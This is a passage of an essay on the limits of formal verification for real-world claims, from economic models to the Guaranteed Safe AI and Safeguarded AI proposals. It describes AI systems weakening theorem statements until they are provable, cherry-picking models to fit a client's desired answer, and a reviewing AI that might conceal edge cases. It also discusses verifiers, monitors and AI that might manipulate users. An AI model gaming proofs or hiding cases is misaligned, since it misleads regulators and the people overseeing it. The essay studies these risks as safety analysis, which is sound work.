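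Fetzer was right that a proof can't make anyone certain about a physical machine, but the same is true of calculations about bridges, and engineers still rely on those. How much a proof tells us about the real world depends on how well its model fits. That fit is easier to check for computer chips, which engineers build to match a model and can test millions of times, than for a labour market, which nobody builds to match a model.

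### What are unrealistic models good for?

Economists have long disagreed about how much false premises matter. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, assuming that each leaf on a tree tries to get as much sunlight as possible lets us predict where leaves will be dense, although leaves don't try to do anything. This is a reasonable defence of a theory that has predicted well in similar cases, but it can't support a new theorem whose conclusion nobody has tested. People are most likely to offer a proof instead of evidence when the conclusion is untested.

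The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends unrealistic assumptions for a different reason. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2009), she compares economic models to Galileo's experiments. Galileo rolled balls down smooth planes to remove most of the friction and see what gravity does by itself. A model can likewise leave out every cause but one. But she argues that economics has few general principles, so theorists must add many specific details, such as Akerlof's multiplier of 1.5, before they can derive anything. The result may then depend on those details rather than on the cause they wanted to isolate, and a more rigorous proof would not remove this dependence.

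Sugden makes the point with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling puts two kinds of coin on a grid and moves any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins end up sharply separated even if each needs only a third of its neighbours to match. Schelling could be read as claiming only that if people lived on a grid, came in two colours and followed these rules, their cities would be segregated. Sugden replies, "That is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem." Schelling wanted to suggest something about real American cities, and deduction can't establish that.

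Sugden thinks induction can help. If Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated, we expect Cleveland to be too, because it is a similar city. An imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how people behave. It also helps if the result is robust. Sugden ran Schelling's model on a computer with different settings and kept getting segregation. But robustness only supports inferences from some models to other models. The inference to real cities depends on credibility, for which Sugden admits he can offer only a few criteria. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, which can be convincing without being true.

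In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik gives more practical advice to economists, which is to check a model's critical assumptions against the facts and not worry much about the rest. He calls an assumption critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the answer, so which assumptions are critical depends on the question. A cigarette tax will probably raise prices whether or not tobacco companies compete, so a model that assumes perfect competition can predict its effect. The same model could be badly wrong about a price cap. A cap reduces sales in a competitive market, but it can increase them if a single company had been keeping its price high.

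### Models that change colour

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) uses that name for models that people use to give advice but defend as mere theory when anyone questions their assumptions. A passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) describes how they arise. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model", perhaps only to explore what follows from certain assumptions. Others start to write that "Q shows that X" and leave out the assumptions. If a critic objects to the assumptions, they reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X should stand until someone refutes it with data.

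One of Pfleiderer's examples is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz called *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*. In their model, banks should fund themselves mostly with debt because customers will pay extra for safe deposits that they can withdraw at any time. DeAngelo and Stulz openly left taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest out of the model. But the title is about real banks, and regulators worry about highly indebted banks partly because of deposit insurance and conflicts of interest.

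Pfleiderer wants economists to check a model's assumptions against what we already know before using it for policy, and to discard the model if they conflict. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them in advance. Testing is better when the data can show which model is right. Often they can't, because several models fit them equally well or because the policy is new, and then the plausibility of the assumptions may be the best evidence available.

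A Lean proof would make a chameleon harder to challenge. Its defenders could accurately call the result "formally verified", and many listeners would assume that the advice had been verified as well as the theorem.

### How much is a perfect check worth?

Some invented numbers help to show what a proof checker contributes. Suppose that an economic argument has a 0.9 chance of being valid. If it is valid, there is a 0.9 chance that the formal statement is faithful, and if it is both, there is a 0.5 chance that the premises are adequate. The whole argument holds with probability

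0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405.

If the kernel then accepts the proof, and we trust the kernel completely, the first number becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.45. If we had instead found better evidence about the market that raised adequacy from 0.5 to 0.6, the product would have risen more, to 0.486.

The probability rises to 0.45 only for arguments that pass. One in ten fails, and the probability that a failed argument holds as it stands drops to zero, so the average over all the arguments is still 0.405. Checking separates valid proofs from invalid ones, but it doesn't improve an argument unless someone repairs the mistakes it exposes.

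The conclusion is more likely to be true than the argument is to hold, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose that when the argument fails, for whatever reason, the conclusion is still true 40 per cent of the time. Before the check, the conclusion has a probability of 0.405 + 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.64. The perfect check raises this to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4, or 0.67, a gain of less than three percentage points.

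Checking helps much more when a proof is likely to contain a mistake, as a long AI-written one may be. If each step of a 50-step proof has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 36 per cent chance of being right.

| Argument | Validity before the check | Faithfulness | Adequacy | Holds, before | Holds, after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short economic argument | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
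| Economic argument with 50 steps | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Theorem in pure mathematics with 50 steps | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The check nearly triples the probability in both of the longer cases, but only the mathematician ends up close to certain. For the economic arguments, adequacy limits the probability to at most 0.5, however good the proof and the translation are.

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the statement to get it through the checker. If an AI system weakens the statement until it has a version it can prove, faithfulness falls. In the first example, if faithfulness drops below 0.81, the checked argument is less likely to hold than the unchecked one.

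### Choosing a model to fit the answer

Adequacy can fall in the same way if someone chooses the premises after the conclusion. Suppose the ice cream companies ask an AI system to show that their merger would lower prices. It writes 40 models with slightly different assumptions about costs, shoppers and rival brands. Prices rise in 36 and fall in four. The companies' lawyers submit one of the four, with a proof that Lean accepts. All 40 theorems are valid, but readers can't tell from the submitted one that the other 39 exist.

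If the AI can nearly always find some model in which the desired conclusion holds, it will produce a proof whether or not the conclusion is true in the real world. The existence of the proof is then no evidence either way. A regulator would have to ask how plausible the proof's premises are compared with those the AI tried and dropped.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An AI told to prove that the merger lowers prices may keep adjusting the assumptions until a proof succeeds. Human theorists do this too. Pfleiderer calls it theoretical cherry picking, and Sugden complains of models whose assumptions seem "cobbled together" to produce a predetermined result. But theorists used to need weeks or months to build a model and prove something about it, which limited how many models they could try, and AI removes most of that limit.

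The equivalent practice in statistics, which economists call specification searching, is well documented. A researcher tries different variables, samples or methods and reports the version that works. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. With a fixed analysis, about 5 per cent of them would have given a significant result by chance. Four common kinds of flexibility, used together, raised this to 61 per cent.

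The choices also tend to follow people's opinions. George Borjas and Nate Breznau studied 71 research teams that analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. Teams whose members favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams whose members opposed it tended to find more negative ones. Their choices of statistical model explained much of the gap.

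AI has already produced economics papers in bulk. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov (2025) searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns and kept the 96 that passed a demanding set of tests. They then had language models write three complete papers about each predictor, each with a different theoretical explanation for the same finding. Some of the papers cited literature that doesn't exist. The explanations were in words, but there is no obvious reason an AI couldn't turn each one into a formal model with a checked proof.

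Such explanations may be very weak evidence. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann compared predictors from peer-reviewed papers with ones they found by mining 29,000 accounting ratios. In both groups, about half of the predictive power remained in later data. Published predictors based on economic theory did no better than the mined ones.

A false result produced by statistical selection usually disappears when someone collects new data. Rechecking a theorem chosen from 40 models doesn't expose the selection, because the proof will pass every time. New data can refute the theorem's premises or its conclusion, but only if someone tests them in addition to checking the proof.

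### Can a formal proof mislead?

Krippendorf and colleagues warn that formalization can do harm in unsuitable fields. Their example is history, in which every event has many causes that are hard to model. They think that an AI that appeared to formalize a historical argument could give it "a false certificate of value". It is easy to produce something of this kind:

```lean
theorem treaty_led_to_war (Treaty Resentment War : Prop)
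    (h₁ : Treaty → Resentment) (h₂ : Resentment → War)
    (signed : Treaty) : War :=
  h₂ (h₁ signed)
```

The premises are that the treaty led to resentment (`h₁`), that resentment led to war (`h₂`), and that the treaty was signed. Lean accepts the proof, and would still accept it if someone replaced every `Treaty` with `Eclipse`. Historians who disagree about the causes of the Second World War disagree about `h₁` and `h₂`, but none of them doubts the last line. If the argument already had a 99 per cent chance of being valid, the check removed a 1 per cent risk and left the disputed premises as uncertain as before.

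The harm would come from readers who thought the certificate covered more than it does. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) tested a similar effect by showing 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one of which had an added sentence containing an irrelevant equation. On average, people rated an abstract higher when it included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. This suggests that formal symbols impress the people least able to evaluate them, although the study tested equations rather than checked proofs.

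Experts can also overestimate what a machine check establishes. Krippendorf and colleagues note that when a proof arrives quickly and compiles, its author feels little pressure to read it and tends to forget to ask whether the definitions mean what they should.

Their warning about history is still too sweeping. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel challenged the belief that the United States could not have grown as it did without railroads. He estimated that moving farm goods by water and wagon instead would have lowered national income in 1890 by only a few per cent. His estimate depended partly on assuming that Americans would have built more canals, and he specified where those canals could have gone.

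Because he did so, later researchers could test it. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) used a network of freight routes and data on land values to estimate that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 60 per cent. They also found that Fogel's extra canals would have made up little of the loss. Part of the argument over whether railroads were indispensable, which is hard to settle, had become an argument about what particular canals could have carried.

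### Narrower disagreements

A proof can't establish its premises, but writing them down can narrow a vague dispute. This is probably the best defence of formalizing real-world claims, and Fogel's case supports it. The two minimum-wage models, for example, narrow a dispute about jobs to one about whether an employer's hiring affects the wage. Even Smith says that trying to prove a program correct is very useful because it forces people to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes in the process.

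Fogel got this benefit without a proof assistant. But Lean rejects a proof that relies on an unstated premise, which a human reader might miss. Checking also settles whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so people with opposing views can stop arguing about the algebra.

Narrowing a dispute doesn't always make it easier to resolve. Economists have known for decades that much of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus comes from two numbers in Ramsey's formula, and they still disagree about what those numbers should be. The list of premises can also distract people from what the model leaves out, particularly if the list is long and looks complete.

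The false alarm at Thule shows that the benefit depends on proving a claim about the world. To prove that an alarm means an attack, the designers would have needed a premise such as "only missiles return a strong radar echo from that direction". Someone reading that premise might well have asked what else could return such an echo. But Smith observes that designers tend to specify what a system does internally rather than its effects on the world. With that kind of specification, they could have proved only that the program raises an alarm whenever the signal has a certain pattern. That theorem would still have been true on the night the rising moon set off the alarm, and none of its premises would have mentioned missiles.

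## What can be done about the parts a proof checker does not reach?

Nobody can prove that a model includes everything important. The model behind the early-warning radar in Greenland, for example, left out the moon, and the system mistook a moonrise for a missile attack. But people can make assumptions easier to find, test whether a definition means what its name suggests, and compare premises with evidence. Testing definitions mainly protects faithfulness, while comparing premises with evidence bears on adequacy.

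### Keeping track of assumptions

Even after someone has checked a finished theorem with `#print axioms`, a later change to a lemma can introduce a new axiom. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* guards against this by making the command an automatic test. The project records the expected axioms for each of its 56 declarations, and the build fails if any list changes. *From Agents to Axioms* applies the same idea to AI-written code, treating every change an agent makes to a library of statistical learning theory as an untrusted proposal that must pass an axiom audit before it is accepted.

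Such an audit catches unfinished proofs, extra axioms, and uses of `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. But it doesn't list ordinary premises, so it doesn't help with adequacy. For example, *Mathematical finance, formally verified* is a Lean library that covers the Black–Scholes model of option prices and has a clean axiom report. The textbook version of that model assumes that a share price's volatility is constant, which traders know is false.

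The paper on commitment gives its main real-world assumption a name, so that readers can't miss it. It studies the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer the stag but may fear that the other will settle for a hare. The paper adds a mechanism through which the hunters attest their intentions, and proves that attesting cooperation is then never the worse choice. The proof depends on an outside service, called an oracle, to report each intention truthfully. Much simplified, that premise looks like this:

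```lean
def Truthful (report : Action → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ intention, report intention = intention
```

The paper also includes one oracle that satisfies its premise, which shows that the premise can be met, and one that doesn't, which shows that the premise excludes something. In the simplified version, the truthful oracle could report whatever the hunter intends, and the untruthful one could always answer "cooperate". Neither example is evidence that a real attestation service would be truthful.

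It is also useful to find premises that a proof never uses. Krippendorf and colleagues mention that linters, which are automatic style checkers, can flag them. A linter would have flagged the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, whose proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. It would not flag the theorem about the treaty and the war, whose proof uses every premise.

### Testing definitions

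Physicists can test a formal definition by proving things that ought to follow from it, much as programmers test code on cases where they know the answer. Krippendorf and colleagues report that many physics projects accept a new definition only if it comes with such proofs.

Someone typing the definition of kinetic energy, ½mv², might write v⁴ instead of v² by mistake. One test is that doubling the velocity should quadruple the energy. The mistaken formula fails because the energy rises sixteenfold. Another test is that a particle with mass 2 and velocity 3 should have an energy of 9. This catches someone who has left out the ½ and gets 18. However, the wrong formula ¼m²v² passes both tests.

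A better check is to find properties that only the right definition has. For kinetic energy, ½mv² is the only formula that is zero at rest and whose rate of change with velocity is the momentum, mv. Mathlib's two theorems about the zeta function determine its definition in the same way. Physicists can also check limiting cases. For instance, a definition of kinetic energy for very fast particles should approach ½mv² as the particles slow down.

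These tests are unreliable if whoever wrote them misunderstood the concept. An AI that overlooks something when it writes a definition may overlook it again when it writes the tests, just as it can in back-translation. Known values from a textbook are safer because they come from a different source than the mistake.

Two people can also formalize a concept separately and prove that their definitions agree. *A trace costs one quantifier* (2026) does something similar within one project, where a theorem connects a definition in the Lean code to the one printed in the paper. Such proofs are a better check on definitions than on theorems, because any two theorems are provably equivalent, but two definitions of "prime" are equivalent only if they agree about every number. If one person had accidentally counted 1 as prime, the proof would fail. The method doesn't help if both people misread a vague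 sentence in the same way.

### Review and reuse

Most users of a library never test its definitions themselves. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two reasons users might still trust a definition. "Trust by authority" comes from a review by someone other than the definition's author, and "trust by reuse" comes from later work that would probably have gone wrong if the definition were wrong.

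AI removes the first kind when it produces code faster than anyone can review it. An AI reviewer helps, but users then have to trust it. The second kind can remain because AI is good at writing tests that a wrong definition would fail. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend using AI for this.

How strongly reuse suggests that a definition is correct depends on who reuses it. More than ten of the papers that Garg formalized build on his library's 76,470 lines about probability. But AI agents wrote both the library and the papers' proofs, and an agent that meets an odd definition may work around it. Reuse by a stranger who needs the definition to agree with an independent result is better evidence. Reuse also provides no evidence for definitions that no important result relies on, such as Garg's definition of Thompson sampling.

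Few people have the skills to review formalizations. Mathlib has long had a backlog of unreviewed contributions, and the Mathlib Initiative now pays mathematicians whose only job is to review them. Physlib has no such staff, and it puts less carefully reviewed work in a separate layer, PhyslibAlpha, so that users can tell the difference. Krippendorf and colleagues also see an incentive problem. Reviewers used to earn recognition by formalizing results of their own, but AI has made that easy, and reviewing earns little credit.

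### Testing premises

A proof that some model satisfies a theorem's premises rules out the worst case, in which the theorem applies to nothing. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that stating assumptions as hypotheses separates this task from deriving their consequences, so different people can do each. But a toy model may satisfy the premises when nothing real does. For the ice cream merger, an example with realistic prices and market shares would be more reassuring than one with two shoppers and a single flavour.

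Sensitivity analysis varies a premise to see when the conclusion changes. The two minimum-wage models were extremes of θ, the percentage by which an employer has to raise pay to hire 1 per cent more people. Its value is 0 with competing employers and 1 with a single employer.

For values in between, employers hire until the last worker's output, 12 − L, equals that worker's wage, L, plus the θL that hiring one more person adds to everyone else's pay. Without a minimum wage, employment is therefore 12/(2 + θ). With a minimum wage of 7, it is 5 whatever θ is. Lean can confirm where the effect changes direction:

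```lean
theorem floor_raises_jobs (θ : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ θ) :
    12 / (2 + θ) < 5 ↔ 0.4 < θ
```

So this minimum wage raises employment if θ is above 0.4 and reduces it if θ is below 0.4. A full version would derive the employment formula from the employers' profits instead of assuming it in the statement. The theorem covers a class of models, and economists can see from it that they need to estimate θ. It also makes it harder to pick a convenient model, because the author has to state where the conclusion fails. Trying many values of θ on a computer could suggest the same pattern, but only a proof shows that it has no exceptions.

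The class still leaves out some restaurants, such as those that respond by raising their prices, so a result that holds for every θ could be wrong about them.

When a premise comes from data, the uncertainty in the data matters too. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a competitive trading card game. A Python program proposes a mix of decks, and Lean checks that no other choice would do better, given the rates at which each deck beats the others. Lean treats those rates as exact fractions, although they are only estimates. The program therefore also resamples the data to imitate the luck in collecting it, and Lean checks the results for the resampled rates as well. Resampling wouldn't reveal that players had changed their tactics since the games took place.

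Forecasters can also estimate how likely each premise is to be true, and a valid proof lets us use those estimates to calculate a minimum probability for the conclusion. If a theorem has five premises, each with at least a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5 = 25 per cent, however the premises are related. Since the conclusion is true whenever all five premises are, it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being true, provided that the formal statement is faithful to the original claim.

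This does not help with idealizations. "All shoppers are alike" has essentially no chance of being true, so the guaranteed minimum probability of the conclusion falls to zero. The economist would first have to replace it with a premise that could be true, such as "at most 20 per cent of shoppers would switch brands after a 5 per cent price rise", and prove the conclusion from that. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of the new premise, and sales data might eventually show whether it is true.

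### A short file for people to read

When people can't read a whole formalization, authors can at least tell them which parts they need to read. The results in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) all depend on ten definitions. The project restates these in one file, and Lean's compiler confirms that each copy still matches the original. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) includes a table with the file and line number of the Lean theorem for each result. Claude Opus 4.7 helped write the roughly 3,700 lines of code, but a referee can run Comparator instead of reading the proofs.

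*A trace costs one quantifier* includes a file that states the main theorem using only Mathlib and a few definitions written out in full. Comparator checks the library against this file, so a reader never has to read the proofs.

These files protect faithfulness only if someone who understands them reads them. Short files aren't always easy to understand. For example, one of the ten game-theory definitions concerns "a formula inside a box named by a term carrying an action constant". People also don't always read short files, as the lack of human review in Garg's library showed.

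Checking statements and definitions gets harder when the author is an AI that knows more than any available reader. A person who knows what to ask can write the statement before the AI starts, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. But an AI that develops a new theory will introduce new definitions, and a reader might approve one without noticing an unusual case in which it gives the wrong meaning.

One response is to show people examples instead of code. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. Ammann directs a British research programme of the same name, which funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. This could work because a problem is often easier to recognize than to find. For example, someone who would never have thought of the empty set can see at once that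 it has no maximum.

A second AI could be rewarded for finding such cases. If it found none, people couldn't tell whether the definition was right or the AI had missed a case or concealed one. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help with this work depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. A powerful AI would send its plans to a verifier instead of acting directly. The verifier would approve a plan only with a proof that it met a safety specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it would not. Because harm depends on what a plan does in the world, the proof also needs a world model, a formal description of what would happen after each action.

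In an electricity grid, for example, the AI might propose how much power each station should produce. The world model would predict the load on every line, and the specification might limit the chance of an overload to one in a million. Nobody would need to understand how the AI arrived at its plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A neural network that simulates the world in a way nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

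They expect every model to be imperfect and want it to represent its own uncertainty. If nobody can predict what a person will do, for instance, the model should allow a range of actions, and the proof has to cover all of them. They also give a simple formula for the risk that the model is wrong. If that risk is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

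(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A guarantee therefore weakens quickly over time unless the model is extremely good. ε is also a premise that someone has to estimate from evidence.

### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody will soon be able to model the most serious threats well enough for formal verification. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

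Biology is even harder. Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more basic objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers analysed the threats directly.

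*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model can support a guarantee by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To rule out an infection, one could compare each of a virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body.

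This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation. But the test covers only the entry routes on its list, and Dickson mentions that someone could also insert the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The designers at Thule also had an incomplete list of what could return a radar signal.

Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a cautious backup if the world stopped behaving as the model predicted. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring tests whether the model still fits. But this approach only works if problems develop slowly enough for the backup to take over.

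People are the hardest part to model. The proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate their users, and in another comment on Ammann's post, a reader asked how anyone could soundly model human psychology. Ammann proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. If the verifier accepts an answer only with proofs that it is correct and that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which leaves it almost no room to convey a message of its own. This could work for some technical problems, but most useful requests have many acceptable answers. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

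Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's authors, responded in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify existing ones. A commenter answered that proving a program withstands attacks is different from proving it harms nothing else. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and a proof would have to account for that bug.

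Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that any AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans would also need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This isn't convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan, while a verifier has to deal with whatever plan the AI proposes. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then examine those assumptions, though they may still find them inadequate.

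### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verifier.

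ARIA has since cancelled a plan to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and verification, and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on verifiers had become less likely.

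The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to build world models. Still, the critics had the fewest objections about software, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

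Software is easier to model than a human body because people wrote it, and much of its environment is also software. But someone still has to choose which threats to consider. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which now use internet connections. A proof that the firewall admits only authorized connections wouldn't cover an attacker with a stolen password.

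Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to climate, disease and economic models, where the evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain. She suggests that verification in those fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.
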